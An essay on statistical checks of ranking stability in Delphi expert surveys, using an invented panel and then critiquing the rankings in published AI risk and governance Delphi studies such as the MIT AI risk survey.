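Few conveners have the resources to repeat a study with other experts and another scale, but they can check a ranking's stability with a short computer program that uses the answers they already have. Delphi reports often give only one relevant statistic, Kendall's W, which measures agreement among the experts but is a poor test of whether the ranking is stable.

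An invented panel of five engineers and three lawyers illustrates all the statistical checks. The panel rated five AI policy proposals from 1 (low priority) to 5 (high priority).

| Expert | Audits | Incident reporting | Licensing | Insurance | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer 1 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Engineer 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Engineer 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Engineer 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
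| Engineer 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Lawyer 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Lawyer 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Lawyer 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Mean | 4.00 | 3.75 | 3.63 | 2.00 | 1.38 |

### Calculating Kendall's W

To calculate W, an analyst first turns each expert's ratings into ranks. Tied items share the average of the places they occupy, so insurance and labels, which engineer 2 rated equally, each get 4.5. The analyst then adds up the ranks each item received. Audits total 15, reporting and licensing 16.5 each, insurance 33.5 and labels 38.5. If the experts had ranked at random, every total would be near 24. If they had all given the same ranking, the totals would be as far apart as possible. W is the actual spread as a share of that maximum:

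W = 12S / [n²(p³ − p)],

where *n* is the number of experts, *p* the number of items, and S the sum of the squared distances between the totals and their mean. Here S is 494, so W = 5,928 / 7,680 = 0.77.

Ties reduce the largest spread that is possible, so a corrected formula subtracts them from the denominator. Each set of *t* tied items adds t³ − t to a sum T, and

W = 12S / [n²(p³ − p) − nT].

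The panel produced eight ties of two items each, which makes T = 48 and raises W to 5,928 / 7,296 = 0.81.

A significance test then checks whether the experts agree more than random rankings would. If they don't, n(p − 1)W roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with p − 1 degrees of freedom. Here it equals 26.0, which random rankings would reach about three times in 100,000. The approximation is less reliable for short lists, so the Delphi study *Developing a readiness evaluation framework for public hospital-led digital home nursing services* did not test W for its five main domains. Analysts can instead shuffle each expert's ranks many times and count how often W is at least as high as the observed value. With very few experts, they can check every possible arrangement, as *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) did for three neural-network designs' rankings of six attack types.

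### Agreement is not stability

Schmidt (1997) set out a statistical method for Delphi surveys that rank items and gave the best-known guide to interpreting W. A value of 0.1 means very weak agreement, 0.3 weak, 0.5 moderate, 0.7 strong and 0.9 unusually strong. In this guide, confidence in the ranks rises with W, from none at 0.1 to very high at 0.9. Other researchers interpret the values differently. A W of 0.75 counts as strong in *Factors that favor or hinder the acquisition of a digital culture* but only as reasonable in *Development and analysis of quality assessment tools*, which notes that no universal interpretation exists.

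The larger problem is that W describes how far individual experts agree, while the published order comes from their average. Averaging over many experts can produce a stable order even if any two of them agree only slightly. The average correlation between two experts' rankings is r = (nW − 1)/(n − 1). From this, a standard formula estimates the reliability of the average ranking, meaning the correlation to expect with the average ranking of a second panel of the same size from the same population:

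reliability = nr / [1 + (n − 1)r] = (nW − 1) / [(n − 1)W].

| W | 10 experts | 30 experts | 100 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| 0.3 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Under Schmidt's guide, a W of 0.3 means low confidence in the ranks, regardless of how many experts took part. That is fair for ten experts but far too pessimistic for a hundred. Ten experts ranking at random would produce a W of 0.1 on average, but the same value from a hundred experts reflects a real shared order.

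A statistically significant W doesn't make a ranking reliable. In *An expert-informed framework of school conditions potentially supporting adolescent physical activity habits*, 16 experts rated the importance of 34 items with a W of only 0.115, yet the result was significant (p = 0.002). The formula puts the reliability of their average ranking at about 0.49, and the study rightly warns that such a result is not a generalizable ranking. Two other papers interpret low values less carefully. *Development of health emergency response capability evaluation framework for primary health institutions* calls coordination among its experts satisfactory with W between 0.16 and 0.20. *Developing a competency framework for operating room nurse specialist training instructors* reports a significant level of agreement even though W fell from 0.157 to 0.112 between rounds. Its chi-squared value barely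 changed because n(p − 1) was about a third larger in the second round.

W can also be high when experts disagree about the order of the top items. All eight experts in the invented panel rated insurance and labels below the other three proposals, and this agreement accounts for nearly all of the panel's W of 0.81. W is 0.01 when calculated for audits, reporting and licensing alone.

W can be low even when experts agree closely. If nearly every expert gives nearly every item the top rating, as in *An external peer review instrument for Korean Medicine clinical practice guideline drafts*, there is little difference between items for the experts to agree on.

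Delphi feedback tends to raise W. In *On the Reliability of Code Comprehension Proxies* (2026), experts ranked eight pieces of computer code by difficulty, and W rose from 0.74 to 0.85 and then 0.93 over three rounds. The reliability formula assumes that the experts answered independently, so it can't be applied to the later values. It also requires every expert to have ranked every item, so it can't be used for surveys like the one by O'Brien and colleagues, where respondents chose their own subjects.

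### Removing experts and splitting the panel

The simplest direct check is the leave-one-out test, which removes each expert in turn and recalculates the ranking. In the invented panel, audits come first all eight times. Reporting and licensing tie for second place when engineer 1, 2 or 3 is absent, and otherwise the order doesn't change.

This test is a poor guide to how a new panel would rank the items, because each shortened panel keeps seven of the original eight members. Even if *n* experts gave every item a random score, the averages with and without one expert would have a correlation of about √((n − 1)/n), which is 0.94 for eight experts and 0.99 for 53. The test is good for finding a single expert on whom a rank depends, such as any of the three who rated the top-ranked research area in O'Brien and colleagues' study.

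Random half-panels are a more demanding check because the two halves have no members in common. An analyst splits the experts at random, ranks the items separately in each half, compares the two lists, and repeats this a few hundred times. If the scores are random, the average correlation between the lists is about zero. Eight experts can be split in half in only 35 ways, so the analyst can easily check them all. Audits never rank first alone in both halves. Whenever they do in one half, the other half contains two or three of the lawyers, and audits tie for first or rank lower there.

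Comparing the rankings from two halves of a panel makes the full panel's ranking look less stable than it is, because each half has fewer experts. If the halves' rankings correlate at *r* on average, rankings from two full-sized panels should correlate at roughly 2r/(1 + r). An average of 0.6 between halves therefore implies about 0.75 between full-sized panels.

A third check is to remove a whole stakeholder group. Without the lawyers, audits' lead over reporting grows from 0.25 points to 1.00. Without the engineers, audits drop to third. An analyst can compare the change with the effect of removing the same number of experts at random, to see whether it reflects the group's views or only the smaller panel. Of the 56 ways to remove three of the eight experts, removing the three lawyers gives audits the largest lead over reporting.

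### Resampling whole experts

The bootstrap puts a range around each rank:

1. Draw *n* experts at random from the panel of *n*, with replacement, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Keep all of each drawn expert's ratings together.
3. Recalculate the means and rank the items.
4. Repeat at least 2,000 times and record the ranks of every item.
5. Discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of each item's ranks. What remains is its 95% rank interval.

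The second step lets each expert's strictness cancel out. Resampling each item's ratings separately would prevent this and usually make the order look less certain than it is.

Drawing eight times with replacement from eight experts gives 8⁸, or about 16.8 million, equally likely draws. The order of the top three depends only on how many times each of three preference patterns appears in a draw, so the exact results are easy to calculate.

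| | Audits | Incident reporting | Licensing | Insurance | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone in first place | 62% | 8% | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| 95% rank interval | 1–3 | 1–3 | 1–3 | 4 | 5 |

In the other 20% or so of draws, two or three proposals tie for first. Licensing has a lower mean than reporting but comes first more often, because its supporters are split between the engineers and the lawyers.

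If the conveners deliberately chose five engineers and three lawyers, they should draw the same numbers of each every time. Audits then outrank reporting in every draw, because every engineer prefers audits by one point and every lawyer prefers reporting by one point. The uncertainty about these two proposals comes entirely from the panel's mix, so conveners may treat the lead as secure if they can defend the five-to-three ratio, but not if they took whoever replied.

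### Correlations and top-*k* overlap

Each of these checks produces pairs of ranked lists, and whether two lists look alike can depend on the measure used to compare them. Suppose one half-panel contains engineers 1 to 4 and the other contains the remaining four experts. The engineers rank audits first, reporting second and licensing third, while the other half-panel ranks those three in reverse order. Both rank insurance fourth and labels fifth.

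Spearman's rank correlation is based on how many places each item moves. With *d* as an item's change in rank,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [p(p² − 1)].

Audits and licensing each move two places, so ρ = 1 − 48/120 = 0.6. Kendall's correlation, τ, is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. Seven of the ten pairs are in the same order and three are not, so τ = 0.4. For the same two lists, τ is usually lower than ρ, and it is easier to interpret because (1 + τ)/2 is the share of pairs in the same order.

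Both measures give the bottom of a list as much weight as the top. If the first and fifth items in a list of 24 swap places, ρ between the old and new lists is still 0.99. A funder who can pay for three projects will care more about top-*k* overlap, the share of the first *k* items that two lists have in common. After that swap, the two lists share only two of their top three items. In the half-panel example, the overlap is 0% for the top one, 50% for the top two and 100% for the top three.

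Those figures show why an analyst should report the overlap for several values of *k*. The top-ten overlap drops when an item slips from tenth to eleventh, but not when one falls from first to tenth. The average overlap expected by chance is *k*/*p*, so sharing five of the top ten is well above chance in a list of 200 but no better than chance in a list of 20.

Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, applied both kinds of measure to the judgments of art specialists. Fifteen experts, five for each of three genres, judged 150 Chinese paintings on five qualities, such as composition. They first rated every painting from 1 to 5. After a two-day break, they compared pairs of paintings, and the researchers turned each expert's choices into a ranking with a scoring method like those used to rate chess players.

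| Check | Direct ratings | Pairwise comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Kendall's W | 0.697 | 0.795 |
| Correlation after removing one expert | 0.953 | 0.975 |
| Top-10 overlap after removing one expert | 0.707 | 0.856 |
| Correlation between random halves | 0.757 | 0.836 |

For direct ratings, removing one of five experts replaced three of the top ten paintings on average, despite a correlation of 0.953. Ties probably explain part of this change. Each genre had 50 paintings, but the mean of five whole-number ratings can take only 21 values, so several paintings will often tie around tenth place.

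The leave-one-out correlation of 0.953 is also weaker evidence of stability than it seems, because five experts scoring at random would still produce about 0.89. The correlation of 0.757 between halves is stronger evidence that the experts ranked the items similarly. It implies a correlation of about 0.86 between two full panels of five, clearly lower than the leave-one-out figure.

Pairwise comparisons did better than ratings on every measure, and Zhao and colleagues report that the advantage remained when they equalised the number of judgments. Comparisons avoid differences in how experts use the rating scale. One expert's ratings averaged 2.30 and another's 3.65, and the share of 1s and 5s ranged from 10% to 81% across experts. But comparisons took about 108 hours of expert time, while ratings took about seven. A Delphi panel of volunteers would probably not accept that for a long list,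 though it might for the ten items nearest a funding cutoff.

### Rescoring the same answers

An analyst can check whether a ranking depends on the rating scale by using the same experts' answers but scoring or combining them differently. This can mean merging neighbouring answers, giving the answers unevenly spaced values, or replacing the mean with another aggregation rule.

| Scoring | Audits | Incident reporting | Licensing | Insurance | Labels |
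|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of 1 to 5 | 4.00 | 3.75 | 3.63 | 2.00 | 1.38 |
| Mean after merging 1 with 2 and 4 with 5 | 2.63 | 2.63 | 2.38 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| Mean with values 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | 9.75 | 7.50 | 7.75 | 2.25 | 1.38 |
| Median | 4 | 4 | 3.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Share of 5s | 38% | 13% | 25% | 0% | 0% |

Audits rank first or tie for first in every row, while reporting and licensing swap places. The analyst should choose the alternative rules before seeing the results, and each rule should be defensible. Otherwise it is easy to pick five rules that happen to agree.

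The order of two items can be stable under one kind of check and unstable under the other. Audits stochastically dominate licensing, so changing the numbers assigned to the answers cannot put licensing ahead, as long as the answers stay in the same order. But licensing outranks audits in 18% of the bootstrap draws.

A stricter check applies every scoring rule to every bootstrap draw, so that the scale and the experts vary together. On the five-point scale, insurance outranks labels in 99.96% of draws. It also stays ahead when points on the scale are merged for the original eight experts. But after merging, only engineer 4 and lawyer 2 still rate insurance above labels, and 10% of draws include neither of them, so insurance and labels tie in those draws. Varying only the scale or only the experts would not have revealed these ties.

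*Opportunity-Sensitive Social Welfare* (2026) applies a similar standard to ranking societies by welfare, which it measures using a parameter that different people would set differently. One society ranks above another only if its lead is statistically secure at every parameter value considered. Conveners could apply the same rule to a range of scale values.

### Why merging old answers is not re-asking

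Merging 4 and 5 into "high" shows how losing that distinction affects the ranking. It doesn't show how experts would have answered on a form with only "low", "medium" and "high", because people choose an answer partly by comparing it with the other options. In the knee-surgery study by Lange and colleagues, for example, far fewer goals passed a 90% threshold on an actual three-point scale than when the researchers merged 7, 8 and 9 on the nine-point scale into one category.

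Zhao and colleagues found a similar gap when they converted each expert's ratings into comparisons, so that a painting rated 4 beat one rated 3. All five experts agreed on 28.7% of these derived comparisons, against 42.4% when they compared the same pairs directly. Some of the difference could be because the experts had already seen the paintings once.

Rescoring can show that a ranking depends on the arbitrary numbers assigned to answers, but a ranking that stays the same after rescoring might still change if experts used a different rating scale. An analyst can merge five answer options into three, but cannot recover distinctions that a three-point scale did not let experts make.

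### Near ties and valid rank intervals

The bootstrap can overstate how stable a ranking is, especially when items have close scores. Suppose two items are exactly equal in the whole population of experts. One will still lead in the panel by chance, often by about one standard error. Because the bootstrap resamples that same panel, it puts the leading item ahead in about 84% of draws, when the correct figure is 50%. Adding experts doesn't help, because the chance lead shrinks at the same rate as the standard error.

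Hall and Miller (2009), in *Using the bootstrap to quantify the authority of an empirical ranking*, proved that when items are nearly tied, the bootstrap distribution of an item's rank doesn't converge to the correct one as the sample grows. One remedy they studied is to draw fewer experts in each resample than the panel contains, which makes near ties look more like ties. However, the right number to draw is hard to choose, and a panel of 20 is already small. They also found cases in genetics where resampling whole individuals gave misleading results and resampling each variable separately worked better. Separate resampling is a poor choice for expert ratings because some experts rate more strictly than others.

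*Confidence Intervals for Recursive Journal Impact Factors* (2022) calls simple bootstrap intervals for ranks too narrow, and *An improvement of Tukey's HSD with application to ranking institutions* (2017) advises against using bootstrap methods for ranks at all.

Mogstad, Romano and colleagues (2020), in *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods*, developed a method that remains valid near ties. Instead of resampling the ranks, it starts from the differences between items. To find the possible ranks of one item, an analyst

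1. estimates the difference between that item and each of the others, with its standard error;
2. puts an interval around each difference, wide enough that all of the intervals are correct at once with 95% probability;
3. counts the items that are clearly better and the items that are clearly worse.

If two of ten items are clearly better than a given item and three are clearly worse, that item's rank is between 3 and 7. Items that the data can't separate share a range. The free software *csranks* (Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues, 2024) calculates these ranges. It can allow for correlation between ratings from the same experts and list every item that might belong in the top *k*.

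A simple version for the invented panel uses the differences within each expert's ratings and allows for all ten pairs of proposals. The three leading proposals again get a range of 1 to 3, but insurance and labels now both get 4 to 5. Insurance leads labels by an average of 0.63 points, or 3.4 standard errors. With eight experts, a lead must be about 2.4 standard errors to be statistically significant in a single comparison, and 4.0 when there are ten comparisons. The bootstrap had given insurance and labels a single rank each. It could only draw from the eight experts, none of whom preferred labels to insurance, but a ninth expert might.

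The method can overturn practical conclusions. Mogstad and colleagues re-examined an experiment that helped poor families in the Seattle area move to neighbourhoods where children from such families had later earned more. The chosen neighbourhoods were the top third by estimated mobility, but they were not statistically distinguishable from the rest. The international ranking of school systems by test scores was much more certain, especially at the top and bottom.

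For lists ordered by how many experts chose each item, Bazylik, Mogstad and colleagues (2024) offer a version that is valid for samples of any size in *Finite- and Large-Sample Inference for Ranks using Multinomial Data*. Each comparison uses only the people who chose one of the two items. For example, 12 experts might name one risk as their top concern and 5 might name another. If the two risks were equally popular, the first would get at least 12 of those 17 votes 7% of the time. The method also adjusts for the number of comparisons.

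Valid intervals can be narrow. In a survey of voters in Greater Melbourne, this method placed the Green Party exactly fourth, while a large-sample bootstrap based on differences gave a range of third to seventh.

### The number of pairs

A list of 24 items contains 276 pairs. If all 24 were equally important, testing each pair separately at the 5% level would produce about 14 false differences on average. The simplest correction divides the 5% by 276. The gap between two items must then be about 3.7 standard errors instead of 2, so confirming a gap of a given size takes more than three times as many experts. The correction is stricter for longer lists, such as the 76 research areas ranked by O'Brien and colleagues, which form 2,850 pairs.

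How much correction is needed depends on the question. *Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for Ranks With Application to Ranking Institutions* (2018) explains that separate intervals are enough for a reader interested in one item chosen in advance, but not for one interested in the whole list. A regulator who wants to know where model theft ranks among 24 risks has to correct for only 23 comparisons, while one who looks through the list for surprises has to correct for all 276 pairwise comparisons.

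### Why first and last places look stable

The first and last items in a ranking can move in only one direction, while items in the middle can move either way. The ends of a list therefore tend to look stable in any check, even if the scores are meaningless.

*Not All Attention Is Equal* (Singh, 2026) measured this effect for a ranking of 21 attention mechanisms, the components that let AI models relate different parts of their input. Singh scored each mechanism from 1 to 10 on three criteria. A simulation then randomly raised each score by one, lowered it by one or left it unchanged, and repeated this 200,000 times. With the three criteria weighted equally, a mechanism's rank changed by more than one place in 67% of runs on average. The bottom three seemed much steadier, at 37%.

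Singh then ran the same simulation on lists with randomly drawn scores. In these lists, ranks changed by more than one place in 33% to 36% of runs for first place, 70% to 78% for the middle, and 28% to 29% for last place. With random scores, the expected figure for the position that the bottom three held was 38%, so their real scores made their ranks no more stable than random scores would have. Singh concluded that the scores could support only broad tiers.

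A Delphi analyst can build a null model by shuffling each expert's ratings among the items and running the same checks on the shuffled ratings. If the top item stays first after an expert is removed in 90% of trials with the real ratings and 85% with shuffled ratings, the real ranking's first place is only slightly more stable than chance would produce.

### How two AI country indices report sensitivity

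Published stability checks are more common for indices that rank countries than for Delphi studies. Researchers build these indices by combining many indicators instead of running Delphi rounds, but the resulting rankings also need to be checked for stability.

In *Global Index on Responsible AI*, Adeleke, Adams and colleagues (2026) ranked 135 countries on how they govern AI. They recalculated the ranking in 47 ways, changing how they rescaled the indicators, weighted each group of indicators, and combined the scores. Replacing ordinary averages with geometric ones, which penalise uneven performance, changed the order most. They also removed one indicator at a time. Removing the most influential one, the share of low-carbon energy, moved countries by a combined total of only 34 places.

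The index lists a range beside each country's rank. Norway is first (1 to 1), China 42nd (40 to 72) and South Africa 77th (48 to 79). These ranges come from only the 15 of the 47 versions that are most like the official method, and they omit each country's highest and lowest rank. Adeleke and colleagues explain this choice and argue that it makes the ranges easier to interpret, but it also makes them narrower than the full set of defensible methods would. Places at the top and bottom look secure, which they describe as common for such indices, but this is partly the effect that Singh measured.

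*The Sentience Readiness Index* (Rost, 2026) ranked 31 jurisdictions on how prepared they are for the possibility that AI systems could have feelings. Language models produced the scores, and people then reviewed them. Moderate changes to the weights produced rankings whose correlation with the original was above 0.99. Switching to geometric averaging gave a rank correlation of 0.98 and moved jurisdictions by 1.1 places on average. Italy moved furthest, from 24th to 29th.

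Repeating the scoring had a much larger effect than changing the weights. Among the 15 jurisdictions with at least three sets of scores, the standard deviation between runs averaged 4.4 points on a 100-point scale, while jurisdictions next to each other in the ranking are 1.2 points apart on average. The Netherlands scored anywhere from 30.4 to 50.3. If the other published scores stayed the same, the lowest of these scores would rank it 19th and the highest would rank it first. The correlation of 0.99 does not capture this variation, because changing the weights reuses the same scores every time.

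Rost therefore recommends reading the index by tiers instead of exact ranks. Tiers remove most of the false precision, but a small difference in score can still separate two countries at a boundary. With the boundary at 40 points, France (40.45) counts as "partially prepared" and Austria (39.25) as "minimally prepared". Rost reports that the United States stayed "partially prepared" in every run, but its lowest score was 38.5, which falls in the "minimally prepared" tier.

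## How firm are the rankings in published AI governance Delphi studies?

The largest Delphi study of AI risks, by Saeri and colleagues, identifies some risks that experts consistently place near the top, but it doesn't settle their order. In two smaller studies, one on European AI policy and one on AI ethics, some of the published rankings are hard to distinguish from chance. None of the three papers reports intervals for its ranks or tests whether the ranks change when experts are removed, but the published numbers are enough for several rough checks of how firm the rankings are.

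### How the MIT study produced its order

Saeri and colleagues, whose core team is mostly at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), ran three rounds between September and November 2025. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed every round. The 24 risks came from the MIT AI Risk Repository, for which members of the same team had earlier sorted 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks into categories.

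Experts named the risks they knew about and judged the severity of only those. The number of experts per risk ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency, with an average of 96, and a typical expert judged about eight risks. Saeri and colleagues required at least ten ratings per risk to treat a result as stable. Every risk easily exceeded that minimum, whereas first place in the survey by O'Brien and colleagues was based on three people's responses. But if opinions vary equally on every risk, the standard error for environmental harm is more than twice that for lack of transparency.

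For each risk, an expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. One expert on discrimination gave 70 points to substantial harm and 30 to severe harm. With the levels numbered from 1 to 5, that is an expected severity of 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 4 = 3.3. Saeri and colleagues averaged the experts' distributions and ordered the risks by mean severity. The experts rated each risk under two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and companies add no further safeguards against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce them.

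In later rounds, the experts saw histograms of the panel's answers and the reasons other experts had given, and the form already contained their own earlier answers. Keeping those answers took no effort, so little change between rounds would be weak evidence that opinions had settled. Because the experts all saw the same feedback, intervals calculated from their final answers may also be too narrow.

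### The first five places

| Risk | Experts | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) |
| Power centralization | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) |
| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) |

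These figures are for a business-as-usual scenario. "Dangerous capabilities" means abilities such as deception or weapons design that could cause mass harm through misuse, misaligned goals or accident. "Competitive dynamics" means an AI race that leads developers or states to release unsafe systems.

Only 0.05 points separate first place from fifth. The average expert could close that gap by moving five of the 100 points up one level. Suppose that the true gap is 0.05, that different people judged the two risks, and that experts' severity scores for a risk have a standard deviation of 0.7, a little below the average of 0.89 for single ratings in the AI security workshop. Panels of this size would then put dangerous capabilities and false information in the wrong order about 32% of the time. Reducing that error rate to 5% would take more than 1,000 experts on each risk.

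The study's own summaries are inconsistent about which risks rank highest. The paper's abstract lists all five risks, but its executive summary and conclusion leave out competitive dynamics, although no risk has a higher mean. *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's public summary of the study, also lists all five, but one of its headings names only dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics and weaponization as the most severe. Power centralization misses that top three by 0.02 points, and the summary gives no intervals to show how little this difference means.

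### Why overlapping intervals do not prove a tie

The intervals for the chance of catastrophe all overlap, but this does not establish that the five risks are tied. Two 95% intervals can overlap even when the difference between the estimates is statistically significant. If two independent estimates have equal standard errors, their intervals overlap until the estimates are 3.9 standard errors apart. A gap of 2.8 standard errors is already significant, because the errors in the two estimates partly cancel.

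The intervals for dangerous capabilities and false information, for example, overlap between 16.9% and 18.1%, although the estimates are 8.7 percentage points apart. Dividing the width of each interval by 3.92 gives standard errors of about 2.4 and 2.3 points. If the two estimates are independent, the standard error of their difference is √(2.4² + 2.3²), or about 3.4 points. The gap is therefore 2.6 standard errors, and one that large would arise by chance only about 1% of the time if the two risks were equal. The evidence is weaker if a reader picked this pair after looking through the table, because even a correction for the table's ten pairs requires a gap of 2.8 standard errors.

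Dangerous capabilities also lead competitive dynamics by 4.9 points, or about 1.4 standard errors. The data are consistent with anything from a two-point lead for competitive dynamics to a twelve-point lead for dangerous capabilities, so they don't show which risk ranks higher or that the two are equal.

The calculation also doesn't account for experts who judged both risks. Suppose all 68 experts on competitive dynamics also judged dangerous capabilities, and their answers on the two risks had a correlation of 0.7. The standard error of the difference would fall from 3.4 to 2.4, and the 4.9-point gap would be barely significant. Readers can't tell from the printed intervals how much the experts overlapped or how correlated their answers were, because each interval describes only one risk.

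### What the severity levels count as equal

Even with a fully representative panel, the order of the first two risks would depend on the numerical spacing between severity levels. Dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics have the same mean, but dangerous capabilities have 4.9 percentage points more at the catastrophic level. Competitive dynamics must therefore make up the difference lower on the scale, so neither risk stochastically dominates the other. If the step from severe to catastrophic counted as two points instead of one, dangerous capabilities would lead by about 0.05, as much as the gap between first and fifth place.

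The study's definitions give some reason to enlarge the step from severe to catastrophic harm. The minimum financial loss rises a hundredfold from substantial to severe harm ($1 million to $100 million), then a thousandfold to catastrophic harm ($100 billion). The minimum number of deaths rises from one to 100, then to a million. Even on a scale that counts every tenfold increase equally, the step from severe to catastrophic is 1.5 times as large as the one below it for money and twice as large for deaths.

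The ten types of harm in the definitions are also hard to compare. A privacy breach affecting more than a million people and an event that kills several hundred thousand both count as severe. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the levels may not match across types of harm, and that authoritarian lock-in, which they class as catastrophic, may be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million. An expert who thinks mainly about privacy and one who thinks mainly about deaths could give the same rating and mean very different things.

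Some experts were also unsure what to count. One asked whether to count all the harm from AI that works less well for some groups, or only the harm beyond what would happen without AI. For example, a biased formula for kidney function can delay transplants, but some of the same patients might also have gone without the expensive test that could replace the formula.

### The 10% line

The study's best-known result is that 18 of the 24 risks have at least a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030 under business as usual. Saeri and colleagues warn that 10% is only a reference level, and that small changes to the severity definitions could move individual risks above or below it.

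After a pilot with six experts, the researchers had already raised the threshold for catastrophic financial loss from $10 billion to $100 billion, because some harms exceed $10 billion every year. They left the upper limit for severe loss at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion fits neither level. One expert wrote that pragmatic measures would struggle to keep losses from AI discrimination below $20 billion a year. Losses at that rate would reach $100 billion over five years and count as catastrophic, but a single year's loss would be too large for severe and too small for catastrophic.

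Chance also affects the count of risks above 10%. The estimate for false information is 12.8%, but its interval extends down to 8.9%, so another panel might have put it below 10%. The other four risks in the table have intervals entirely above 10%. Eighteen is a reasonable estimate of the count, but a different panel could easily have produced a slightly different number.

Environmental harm is a less secure case. It is one of five risks that stay above 10% under pragmatic mitigations, but its estimate of 12% comes from 34 experts, the study's smallest group. If their answers varied as much as those of the experts on false information, the standard error would be 3.4 points. More than a quarter of such panels would then give an estimate below 10%, even if the true mean were 12%.

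### One panel, several top fives

Saeri and colleagues published more than one measure of priority, so readers can compare the lists.

| Place | Mean severity, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, pragmatic mitigations | Share naming it a top-three concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dangerous capabilities (3.49) | Dangerous capabilities (12%) | Weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%) |
| 2 | Competitive dynamics (3.49) | Weapons and cyberattacks (12%) | Power centralization (23.5%) |
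| 3 | Weapons and cyberattacks (3.49) | Environmental harm (12%) | Disinformation and influence (22.1%) |
| 4 | Power centralization (3.47) | Inequality and unemployment (11%) | Loss of consensus reality (21.6%) |
| 5 | False information (3.44) | Power centralization (11%) | Dangerous capabilities (21.6%) |

Three risks are in all three columns: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and power centralization. If the lists were unrelated, they would have about 0.2 risks in common on average. The lists share many experts, so they don't independently confirm each other, but the evidence that these three risks are priorities is much stronger than the evidence that any one risk ranks first.

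A risk's rank can depend heavily on the measure used. Competitive dynamics tie for the highest mean severity in the study, but under pragmatic mitigations their chance of catastrophe falls to 7%, well outside the top five. False information is fifth by mean severity but no better than seventh by chance of catastrophe under business as usual, behind AI misalignment at about 17% and governance failure at about 14%. The interactive chart on the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Severity & Concern* page sorts risks by chance of catastrophe unless the viewer switches to mean severity, so its default order differs from the paper's.

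The votes for top concerns are also close. The percentages are consistent with 213 respondents rather than the full panel of 272, which implies 57 votes for weapons and cyberattacks, in first place, and 46 for dangerous capabilities, in fifth. Each expert could name up to three risks, so many may have named both. The gap between the two is statistically significant only if more than three-quarters of those who named dangerous capabilities also named weapons and cyberattacks.

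Overreliance ranked 20th by severity but eighth by top concerns, and near ties can't explain the difference. The question differed between the two rankings, and so did the respondents, since only the 111 experts on overreliance judged its severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that risks outside an expert's field may seem more salient, or that experts worry about harms the severity definitions miss. Counting only the concern votes of those 111 experts would help separate these explanations. If they also often named overreliance as a top concern, the change in question would explain more of the difference than the choice of experts.

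AI welfare, the possibility that AI systems could be harmed, should not have a rank. None of the ten types of harm covered harm to AI systems, and experts said they struggled to apply the scale. Saeri and colleagues left this risk out of their figures and warned against reading its low ratings as a judgment that it is unimportant. The claim that all 24 risks have more than a 5% chance of catastrophe still includes it.

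### Consensus and the responsibility gap

Some of the study's conclusions don't depend on the order of the risks. For most risks, the experts' median rating of responsibility was 4 or 5 out of 5 for general-purpose AI developers and governance bodies, and 2 or 3 for the affected public. The pattern was reversed for vulnerability, where users and the public had medians of 4 or 5 on nearly every risk. Renumbering the answers while keeping their order can't reverse these gaps, and they recur across many risks and different groups of experts.

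Saeri and colleagues are less clear about how often the experts agreed on these ratings, because they define consensus in three ways. In the main text, they require at least 90% of answers to be within one point of the median and more than 60% to be exactly on it. In the supplement, they lower the second figure to more than 50%, and in the figure notes they give only the 90% rule. If 55 of 100 experts answer 5, 36 answer 4 and 9 answer 3, the item meets the supplement's rule but not the main text's. The difference doesn't affect the severity order, since they applied no consensus threshold to severity.

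The choice of rule does affect the finding that experts agree most at the extremes. Among ratings of how vulnerable each actor is to each risk, 81% of those with a median of 5 reached consensus, compared with 14% of those with a median of 3. But a median of 5 means that more than half the answers are 5, so those items always meet the 50% requirement, while items with a median of 3 can fail it. The 90% rule is easier to meet at a median of 3, where it accepts three different answers, than at a median of 5, where it accepts only two. The experts may well agree more about extreme cases, but the two percentages alone don't measure by how much.

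The effect of mitigations is also consistent. Mean severity fell for all 24 risks, by 0.36 to 0.53 points, and every drop remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The same experts judged both scenarios, so strict and lenient raters don't distort the comparison. However, the direction of the change is not surprising, because few experts would expect cost-effective safeguards to make a risk worse. The drops are too similar to show which risks would benefit most, and experts may have imagined different safeguards.

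Policy researchers have already used the results for a purpose that requires only a rough ranking. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) compares the results with the risks and sectors that US federal AI governance documents cover. If few documents address a risk that experts consider severe, that gap matters whether the risk ranks second or fifth.

### What the public data could settle

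Saeri and colleagues have put their data online, so stricter checks are possible. The most useful would be a bootstrap that resamples experts and keeps each expert's ratings together. Comparing two risks only among the experts who judged both would remove the effect of some experts rating more strictly than others, but would leave a smaller panel. First-round answers would show how much of the order existed before any feedback.

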